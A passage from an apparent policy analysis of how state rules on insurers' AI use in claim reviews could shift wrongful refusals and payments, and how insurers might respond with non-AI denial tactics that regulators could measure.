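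Rules that restrict only one side's use of AI would change who wins. If human-review rules kept the insurer's costs unchanged while AI halved the hospital's, then under the earlier contest model there would be about 4.4 fewer wrongful refusals and about 6.7 more wrongful payments per 100 claims. That would reduce overall harm if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. It almost certainly does when a patient is about to lose rehabilitation, but this is much less clear when a hospital and an insurer are disputing a billing code that changes the payment by $30.

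Insurers could also respond in ways the rules don't cover, such as asking for more documents, using fixed rules to lower billing codes, or denying more claims on administrative grounds that need no clinician. Nobody has shown that state AI laws have caused such a shift. Regulators could check by comparing the reasons for denials before and after a law took effect, both in that state and in states without such a law. They could also use self-funded plans run by the same insurers as a comparison, since most of these laws don't apply to those plans.
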